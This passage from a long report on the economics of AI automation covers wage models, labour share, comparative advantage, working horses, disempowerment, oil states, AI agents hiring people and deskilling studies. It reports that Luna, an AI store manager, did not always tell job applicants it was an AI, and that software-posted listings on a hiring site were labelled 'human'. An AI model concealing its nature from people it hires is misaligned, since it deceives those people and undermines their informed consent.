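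Whether maintainers' wages rise or fall depends on when engineers learn to build the robots. If engineers know how from the start, firms begin using the robots when compute reaches 4, and the wage rises to 1 and stays there. If engineers invent them only when compute has reached 10,000, the wage falls from 50 to 1. Restrepo describes both a gradual transition, in which firms wait for enough compute, and an abrupt one, in which they wait for an invention.

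Upkeep currently looks closer to the abrupt kind, because data centres still lack a robot that can do a technician's whole job. But manufacturing enough robots would take years, so wages would probably fall over several years too.

The wage also depends on which machines improve. If AI becomes twice as efficient at everything, a technician saves half as much compute, but each unit of compute produces twice as much, so the wage stays the same. If only repair robots improve, technicians' pay falls, while other people gain from the cheaper repairs.

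### How small labour's share could become

Restrepo also calculates an upper limit on the share of income that people can earn by working. The limit is human computing capacity divided by the combined capacity of people and machines. Restrepo cites estimates of the human brain's capacity that range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the lower figure, ten billion people have a combined capacity of 10²⁶ operations per second.

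| Machine compute (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 10²⁷ | 9% |
| 10²⁸ | 1% |
| 10²⁹ | 0.1% |

The wage in the model is the same in every row. Total output grows about 500-fold from the first row to the last, and nearly all of the increase goes to whoever owns the compute.

Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹, still far from the first row. But the last row is only a thousandfold increase from the first. By Restrepo's figures, world compute grew that much between 1980 and 2007 and has done so again since, so the labour share could fall from half to almost nothing in about two decades.

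The labour share depends on how much compute a machine needs to do a person's job, and brain capacity is a rough stand-in for that. Zhu assumes that one leading chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, can match a senior office worker. With that figure, the labour share would fall to 50% when machine compute reached 10²⁵ operations per second. With the highest brain estimate, the threshold would be 10²⁸. The difference changes the date by decades but not the eventual result.

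Workers don't have to be poor even if their share of income is tiny. Restrepo argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could gain by moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they used to produce, and in a competitive economy they would do so.

In *Discussion*, the published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this reassures today's workers. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy in which machines do none of the work, but today's workers already benefit from working with machines. In the example above, a maintainer who works alongside 100 units of compute earns 5 before robots can do repairs and 1 afterwards. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of workers' jobs.

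They also show that output could grow without limit even if some tasks still needed people, as long as machines did a set of tasks that can sustain growth by itself. Professional sport may always need people, because spectators want to watch human effort. That would not stop machines from taking over power stations, since most customers don't care who replaced a transformer.

### If machines never master some repairs

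Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, is more optimistic about maintainers' pay. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, can take far more computing than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara changes Restrepo's model so that some essential physical work is impossible to automate, or compute stops growing before there is enough to automate that work.

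If compute grows without limit but one essential physical job stays human, workers can keep a constant share of income. In Bara's formula, as in the square-root example above, that share depends on the weight of physical work in production. If physical and cognitive work were harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, workers' share would rise, for the same reason that scarce maintainers did well in the example with 100 machines.

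Bara says that Restrepo assumed every task takes the same amount of compute to automate, but Restrepo's formula already lets that amount differ between tasks. A repair that takes ten million times as much compute as a piece of desk work is still automated, only later. Bara reaches a different result only by making the amount infinite or by capping the supply of compute.

Bara's numerical example gives cognitive and physical work equal weight. It assumes that machines need ten million times as much compute for an hour of physical work as for an hour of cognitive work, and that total compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines can then do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Labour's share of income starts at 100%, drops to 50% at the first date and reaches zero after the second.

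The 92-year figure is not a forecast, and it may rest on a unit error. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10²² operations per second, then uses that number as the total for a year. A year at that capacity would be about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. With this correction and Bara's other numbers, machines could do the physical work after about 6 years. But the example assumes only about 500,000 full-time workers. Using 50 million, in line with Cotra's guess that AI needs tens of millions of people, raises the corrected estimate to about 29 years.

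It is hard to believe that automating repair work would have an infinite cost. Technicians do the work with finite bodies and brains, so there is no obvious physical reason why a machine never could. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a more plausible case, in which wages may rise forever if there is always enough work too complex for the machines of the day, even though every task is eventually automated. Maintainers would then have to keep moving to harder faults as robots learned to fix the easier ones.

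A ceiling on compute is easier to imagine. Thompson and colleagues note that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for many computer vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halves every year. Better algorithms can make up for slower chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. In Restrepo's model, a ceiling on compute would let maintainers keep their share of the economy, but it would also end growth.

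### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to stay employed even if machines become better at everything. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the idea that trading partners gain when each does the work it is relatively best at. This implies that even the worst worker has something useful to offer.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith supposes that a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. As long as compute is limited, its owner should use it for engineering and leave medicine to the human doctor. Smith argues that this stays true however much compute there is, because a richer society will always find more valuable uses for it.

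Restrepo agrees that people could still earn something, but argues that machines would do some of the doctoring too. As AI does more engineering, each additional hour of engineering becomes less valuable, and using AI for medicine as well eventually becomes worthwhile. Restrepo compares this to trade between a large country and a small one, where the large country makes both goods and sets their relative price. If there were so many AI doctors that an AI appointment was worth only $100, a human appointment would be worth $20.

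Trade can benefit both sides even when one can't make a living from it, so comparative advantage doesn't tell us whether $20 is enough to live on. The economist Anton Korinek makes this point in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*.

Smith accepts much of this. His argument holds only if AI is limited by something that doesn't also limit people, such as a shortage of chips. If the limit is energy or land, which people also need, AI owners could bid up the price until ordinary people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks chips are more likely to remain the limit because chip factories keep getting more expensive. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve.

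But a shortage of chips protects people only while chip factories are hard to build. If machines learn to build and maintain the factories, chips should become plentiful, and energy and land are likely to become the limiting resources. The self-sufficient AI that Cotra describes would weaken the protection that Smith describes at about the time that people lost their role in upkeep.

Comparative advantage also depends on a person adding something to the work. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which people bring useful skills but make coordination harder, especially in larger firms. When AI becomes good enough at coordination, large AI firms undercut the small firms that employ people, and human wages fall to whatever people could get elsewhere. A maintenance crew could have the same problem. If ten robots have to stop for safety whenever a technician enters the room, the lost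 robot time may cost the owner more than the repair is worth.

### Competing with machines for land and energy

In one of Korinek's models, people and machines compete directly for resources. He introduces it by imagining a visitor from another galaxy who sees machines beeping and people hurrying to attend to them. "When they cry, we plug them into little outlets," he told the Darden School of Business. He thinks the visitor would see two moderately intelligent species living in symbiosis.

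In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) models people and machines in the same way. Both supply work, use resources to maintain themselves, and depend on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Supporting more machines leaves less for people when the machines are unproductive, but more productive machines can help support a larger human population. An economy with only machines is also possible in the model.

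A fixed supply of land can push wages down even while total output rises. Suppose output is the square root of the product of labour and land, and machines that work like people increase the amount of labour a hundredfold. Output rises tenfold. An hour of work earns a tenth of what it did, while an acre earns ten times as much, so an hour's pay rents only a hundredth as much land as before. If technology then made everything ten times as productive, the wage would return to its old level, but rents would rise tenfold again. An hour's pay would still rent only a hundredth as much land as it did originally, though workers might need less land if farming also improved.

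In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that wages may fall too low to live on. When wages fell below subsistence in the past, people died, workers became scarcer and wages recovered. If machines can replace the missing workers, wages can keep falling until they reach the cost of running a machine. Innovation could hold wages up for many years, but Barnett expects physical limits to slow it eventually. Even at 1% annual growth, productivity would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

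Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes these figures to "economic models", but they are Barnett's own judgement. The argument about physical limits does little to support the 20-year figure, because Barnett thinks those limits are still far away. That figure depends more on whether AI workers multiply much faster than the factories, railways and other equipment they need.

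Scarce land also undermines Restrepo's argument about a zone without AGI. People in the zone would have to outbid machine owners for fields and power. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy. He adds that people own these resources, so their wages and rents together would still rise. That helps people who own land, but those with only their labour to sell could still end up with less.

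### What happened to working horses

Work can have some value and still not cover the worker's keep, as happened with horses. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes a passage which points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

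The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports almost 26 million in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The decline sped up from about 3% a year before 1940 to about 10% a year in the 1950s.

Earlier inventions did not have this effect. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how railways destroyed the long-distance coach business. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one in about three years. But trains brought so many goods and passengers to the stations that the number of English horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses lost their work only when motor vehicles and tractors could do nearly all of it.

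The essay uses a made-up example to explain why comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing. If it ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. The horse is worth keeping only if the profit on those 10 ton-miles exceeds the cost of its upkeep. The horse's work is valued in the same way as human work in Restrepo's wage, with tractor time in place of compute.

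The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that wasn't enough to help horses, which also needed stables and people's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that tractors saved American farmers about 760 million hours of animal care in 1944.

Comparing workers to horses makes people's prospects look too good in one respect. Tractors don't eat hay, so replacing horses with them freed land that had grown feed. Cropland used to feed American horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. AI systems, however, use electricity and land that people also want, so they could raise people's cost of living.

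In other respects people are much better placed than horses. Better tools can make technicians more productive, whereas a horse pulled no harder in 1960 than in 1910. Whether this keeps technicians' wages up depends on how fast those tools improve compared with machines that need no technician. Horses' owners decided how many foals to breed, so the population could shrink without much killing. As late as 1940, the number of horses slaughtered in federally inspected plants was only 6% of the decline in the farm herd. By 1956 it was nearly half, mostly for pet food. People decide for themselves whether to have children. In many countries they can also vote for governments that will support them.

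People can also own property, which could support them after machines take over their work. A farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for feed, and a horse that owned that land could have kept eating after a tractor replaced it.

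## Who owns the machines and directs the people who tend them

Property can support people after machines take over their work, but owning a machine is only one way of controlling it. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a chipmaker owns a small part of its factories, but she has no say in how they run. The company's managers decide which chips to make, and a shift supervisor tells the technicians which pumps to open.

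These kinds of control affect maintainers differently. Suppose an automated food factory in a town of 1,000 adults earns $10 million a year after paying for materials and energy. It pays 20 maintainers $50,000 each, which leaves a profit of $9 million. Later, robots take over the upkeep for $500,000 a year.

| Owner | A maintainer's income now | The same person's income from the factory after the robots arrive |
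|---|---|---|
| Outside investors | $50,000 | $0 |
| The town's 1,000 adults, in equal shares | $59,000 | $9,500 |

Ownership also affects what the factory makes. Investors might switch to pet food for export if it paid better than bread, while the town's residents might vote to keep making bread.

An AI manager could run the factory for either owner without changing any figure in the table. But it would change the maintainers' working day, because it would choose which bearing they replaced next and could watch them do it. If beginners could follow its instructions, it could eventually change the maintainers' pay too, since the factory would no longer need experienced people.

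### Why companies and governments have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without human work and spending. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But the paper argues that this dependence matters more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

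Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of the country's income is paid to people for their work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and can afford it because somebody pays for the buyer's own work, so nobody in the chain has to care about the customer. If AI did all this work, people would no longer earn wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

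Governments need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. A government that lives on income tax loses money if its citizens are too ill or uneducated to work, but one that taxes AI companies loses much less. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks losing their loyalty. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both checks.

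This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on human workers lose customers to companies that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

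Taxing the machines and sharing out the money would deal with lost wages, but it would make people depend on a government that no longer needed them. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) likewise argues that people who live on redistributed income in a fully automated economy can do little if those in control stop paying.

If this argument is right, maintenance work protects people as long as machines need it, but it mainly protects the people who do it. A government whose AI systems needed ten million maintainers would have an economic reason to train and look after those ten million and their families, but no such reason to look after everyone else.

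Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them. They vote, and younger people expect to be old one day. So a government can look after millions of people whose work it doesn't need, at least while other people's taxes pay for it. It is much less clear whether it would still do so if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position.

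### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most of them depend on oil revenue. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put every government in this position. Many countries rich in oil or minerals have done worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies, partly because their rulers gain little from educated and healthy workers. If revenue came from AI instead of workers, governments and companies everywhere would have the same reason to stop investing in people.

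Drago and Laine argue that teaching jobs could disappear even if people always want human teachers, because parents without wages can't pay for schools and a government that doesn't need educated workers has little reason to.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil, Drago and Laine would take that as a sign that the curse had begun.

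Oil states differ widely in how much their people benefit from the income. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, both have since had long-ruling autocrats, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman used the money to pay for a welfare state, but in Equatorial Guinea it enriched a small circle around the president. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

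Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but don't find it reassuring, because a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones might have little to fear from a revolt. They also expect AI to be harder on people than oil has been. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them, but AI keeps improving.

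Norway is a more encouraging example. Its government invests oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

The best reply to the intelligence curse is that Norway, a democracy, has shared its oil windfall well, and many of the countries building AI are already democracies. But Norway still needs its workers. If oil supplies 30% of its public revenue, the other 70% comes from elsewhere, much of it from people who work. Norway's example therefore leaves open what a democracy would do if it didn't need its workers.

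The Gulf states come closer to an economy that separates work from wealth. Migrant workers do much of the manual labour there, including maintenance, while citizens get most of the benefits of the oil. The law determines who shares in the wealth, and a migrant technician doesn't gain a claim to that wealth by keeping the machinery running.

### When machines can pay for more machines

Workers provide money as well as labour for automation, since their pension contributions and bank deposits help pay for new factories and data centres. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when automation could continue without this money, a point they call *breakaway*.

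Their model has three inputs. Physical capital (K) covers buildings and ordinary machinery, and human labour (L) is people's work. Artificial labour (Λ) does a worker's job, but investors can own it and build more of it, as they can with a machine. Human and artificial labour combine into a total amount of labour, M, which then combines with capital to produce output, Y:

M = [(1 − β) × A × L^ρ + β × Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

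Y = K^α × M^(1−α)

Here β is the share of tasks that machines do, and A measures how much AI helps people with the rest. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is higher when machines replace people more easily, and α is the share of income that goes to physical capital.

People save part of each kind of income, at rates that may differ. Breakaway depends on the savings that come from machines:

Surplus = savings from capital income + savings from artificial labour's income − cost of maintaining and extending automation

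The economy reaches breakaway when this surplus is zero or more. The cost includes replacing worn-out equipment, so sturdier machines would bring breakaway closer.

In the example below, owners save 40% of the income from machines and workers save 10% of their wages.

| | Before breakaway | After breakaway |
|---|---|---|
| Income from physical capital | 30 | 30 |
| Income from artificial labour | 20 | 40 |
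| Wages | 50 | 30 |
| Savings from machine income | 20 | 28 |
| Savings from wages | 5 | 3 |
| Cost of maintaining and extending automation | 23 | 25 |
| Surplus without workers' savings | −3 | 3 |

Total income is 100 in both columns. The economy reaches breakaway only because income has moved from workers, who save little, to machine owners, who save a lot. Even if total income fell to 95 and were divided the same way, owners would save 26.6, still enough to cover the cost. Edhan and Hellman count among their main results that automation can pay for itself even while it makes the economy slightly less productive.

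An economy that reaches breakaway can also drop back. It stays there only if each advance in automation brings in at least as much new saving from machine income as it adds to the cost of continuing. This gets harder as fewer tasks are left to automate. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1% of all tasks costs five times as much when machines already do 90% of them as when they do 50%. The cost may level off if automation slows as fewer tasks remain.

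Breakaway differs from Cotra's self-sufficiency. In the second column, workers still earn 30% of all income, and production might stop without them. Investors would still need technicians to repair the machines, but they would no longer need the technicians' savings to buy new ones.

Breakaway doesn't have to make workers poorer either. In the model, adding artificial labour raises total wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If that share is a third, the threshold is 3, about the same as in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*. But in the model this is separate from the effect of machines taking over more tasks, which can shrink wages to almost nothing.

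### Whether workers can buy in before their wages fade

Breakaway would benefit workers who owned the machines. Edhan and Hellman's model sorts savings by the kind of income they come from, so a technician's dividends count as machine income. They note that ownership determines who receives this income, but their model doesn't predict who the owners will be.

It does suggest that workers shouldn't wait. Investors who expect wages to shrink may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth having. This assumes that outside money costs investors more than their own, for example because they have to pay banks to arrange it. Even after investors stop needing workers' money, workers can still buy existing shares from anyone willing to sell, but they would have less power to insist on good terms.

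For an ordinary maintainer, the bigger obstacle is time. Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year, lives on $40,000 and puts the other $10,000 into shares. The table shows how much the shares would earn each year, before tax and inflation.

| Years of saving | Yearly income at a 5% return | Yearly income at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6,300 | $15,900 |
| 20 | $16,500 | $57,300 |
| 30 | $33,200 | $164,500 |

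This person's investments would take 33 years to produce the $40,000 a year they live on at a 5% return, or 17 years at 10%. If AI needs people for another fifty years, which is Lee's median forecast, most maintainers could buy enough shares to live on. If it needs them for only ten, as Cotra forecasts, very few could, unless an automation boom brought exceptional returns. Even then, early investors might already have pushed up share prices.

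Samsung's memory workers are much better placed. Some could expect a $416,000 bonus in the first year, which would earn about $20,800 a year if invested at 5%. The income from three such bonuses would replace the ordinary maintainer's wage. But a cobalt miner in the Congo, whose work the same chips may depend on, has almost nothing to invest. Leaving everyone to buy in individually would therefore turn today's differences in pay into permanent differences in wealth.

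A government could avoid this by buying shares for everyone. Norway's fund is the obvious model. At a 4% return, its $300,000 per person would bring in about $12,000 a year, which is useful but well below a Norwegian wage. Norway paid for the fund by selling oil abroad. A country with no AI companies would have to find the money somewhere else, and it couldn't tax foreign-owned companies operating abroad. Lee's worker at the mine in Chile might help supply American data centres for years without owning any part of them.

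The form of ownership matters too. A government fund keeps people from selling their shares in a bad year, but it leaves them dependent on the government, the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Shares in people's own names give them property that a court can defend. But people who are short of money will sell, and a few buyers could end up with most of the shares. A law could ban such sales, though a later government could repeal it.

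Employee shares like Samsung's avoid some of these problems but leave out everyone who doesn't work for a profitable company. A mixture would probably be safest, because a government would have to break several promises at once to leave people with nothing. It would work best if people received the shares while their labour still gave them some bargaining power.

### People who take orders from an AI

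An AI could direct maintainers long before robots could replace them. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Cotra asks whether a thousand such people could keep a population of AI systems running. Lee thinks society could work this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but only with tens of millions of people. If a thousand were enough, he says, the AI could use robots instead and keep repairing them, even if they broke down every week. He doubts people would accept such a life, and hopes they wouldn't.

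The earpiece would also weaken maintainers' bargaining position. Brynjolfsson points out that workers have power when their knowledge exists only in their heads, because a company can't own it until it is in a computer. A technician who can tell from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail is hard to replace. If an AI recognises the sound and tells whoever is nearby what to do, the company still needs someone to maintain the pump but can use almost anyone.

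People already compete for work that software offers. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 listings collected from the site that month. Software had posted 99 of them through channels meant for programs, although a person may have been behind some. The median pay was $25 per worker. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, and the site claimed 539,000 registered workers for about 12,000 places. Applicants had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was hiring them, because nearly every listing was labeled "human", including all 99 from the software channels.

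Most of the tasks have little to do with maintaining machines. Semafor lists counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. It also reports that an AI agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when supplies ran low. In a claim published by Y Combinator, which backs it, the company says it is using the site to run an AI-managed laundromat and to collect data for robotics firms. That data could help robots learn to do the work themselves.

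Signing up for RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, is much easier than getting paid. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the site's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups, but a reporter who tried it for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. JURIST also notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so no country wrote its labour law with such an employer in mind.

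By the end of May, some listings carried a label that identified the requester as an agent or bot. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, compared 72 of these with 676 labelled as human. The agent and bot listings more often involved physical action (75% against 45%), as one would expect if agents hire people mainly for physical work. They also more often included repeated checks on the worker (39% against 17%), but that difference reversed when YeckehZaare left out a single requester name. The 72 listings came from only 20 requester names, and nobody had verified the labels, so better data are needed to draw conclusions about AI employers.

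An AI agent called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave it $100,000 and told it to open the shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, sometimes after a single phone call of five to fifteen minutes. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also watches its employees through the shop's security system.

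Luna was a lenient boss, mostly because it was incompetent. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. After Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and assess the employee, Luna recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Other employees were unhappy too, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes a description of working under Luna as "nauseating and disgusting".

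The shop separates all three kinds of control. Luna decides what to sell and gives the orders, but Andon Labs supplied the money and is the legal employer. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs guarantees the staff's pay. The employees are safer with a human employer behind the AI because they have somebody to appeal to or sue. But they have very little authority of their own. When two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, the employee in the shop couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it.

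In Lee's scenario of a society run through earpieces, the AI would not be acting for a human employer. Current AI managers seem far from ready for that. At the shop, Luna has yet to make a profit and once emailed the whole staff for help after losing the rota. Lee also doubts that people would accept such orders, but the applications to RentAHuman weaken that doubt, since they show that plenty of people will run an errand for an unknown employer for $25. People may feel differently about doing this for their whole working lives, especially if they have other ways to earn a living.

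### Votes against data centres

People can also control machines without owning them or working on them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states considered 41 local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add a review of large industrial projects.

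The measures included bans, temporary halts, limits on power use and requirements for voter approval. In Ohio, 76% of voters in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard supported bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the power limits were 25 megawatts, about a fiftieth of the capacity of the Stargate site in Texas.

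Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. A campaign group it cites estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the industry gained very little from its spending. An organiser in Florida told Capital B that people kept bringing up their electricity bills, so many voters were probably thinking about the cost of living rather than who should control AI.

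This kind of power doesn't depend on anyone's job. A pensioner's vote counts as much as an electrician's, and both would count the same if robots did all the electrician's work. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments respect votes partly because they need the voters. But these votes counted even though the data centres hadn't been built and town councils didn't need the voters' labour to run them.

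The votes let people block new machines but give them little control over existing ones. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. A town that votes against a new data centre may also enrich the owners of an old one nearby. National Law Review predicts that limits on construction will make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners will face less competition and can charge higher rents.

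Developers may also move their projects to other states, according to analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A town that blocks a data centre can keep out the noise and protect its water, but it can't decide how many data centres the country builds, who owns them or what they do.

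## How people come to depend on machines they can no longer repair

Voters can hardly reject the machines that already supply their water, as they could an unbuilt data centre. People usually become this dependent without deciding to. At a waterworks, for example, staff may set the valves and chemical doses by hand until the owner installs a computer that does it better. The staff stop practising, and after some years they are slower at the work and make more mistakes. The owner sees no reason to teach newcomers something the computer does well. Once the last of the old staff have retired, going back to hand control would mean finding teachers elsewhere and supplying bad water while people learned.

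*Deskilling* happens when people lose an ability because they have let a machine take over its use. E. M. Forster described an extreme case in his story "The Machine Stops" (1909). Most people in the story live alone in small underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and medicine and lets them talk to one another at a distance. A Mending Apparatus repairs the Machine. When the Mending Apparatus breaks down too, nobody knows how to repair anything, and people put up with the growing faults until the Machine stops and they die.

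Researchers have measured much smaller losses than Forster's, over much shorter periods, and their results don't all agree.

### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

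In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experts, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

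The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what they had practised for decades, especially as they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to help become less attentive without it. They cite experiments in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI, and found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. People can probably correct a lapse of attention much faster than they can relearn a skill.

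Something other than AI may also have caused part of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been less careful, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

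In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

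| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors were no better or worse afterwards than at the start. They suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect may wear off. The AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so they had little reason to rely on it.

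The two results are closer than they look. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding something fell by an estimated 31% in Poland and 7% in Norway, but both estimates are uncertain, and a true fall of 11% to 24% would fit either study. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

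AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, found that trainees who had learned with AI later scored better on measures of quality. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study, and treats that evidence as an early signal.

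### Pilots without their navigation computer

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, though only two of them ever practised with all the automation off.

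The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. All had learned this older method of navigation in training, but none still practised it.

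The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was in time. When the altimeter was faulty, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude. When a blocked sensor gave false airspeeds, 15 let the aircraft come close to a stall, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

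Attention seems to matter too. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds were off the flight 2% of the time while they were operating the automation and 25% of the time when they left it to run by itself.

But nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they got used to automation, and the researchers had no comparison group. The experiment shows what the pilots could not do reliably, but it can't show how much skill they had lost, because some may never have been very good at those tasks.

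### Students who practised with GPT-4

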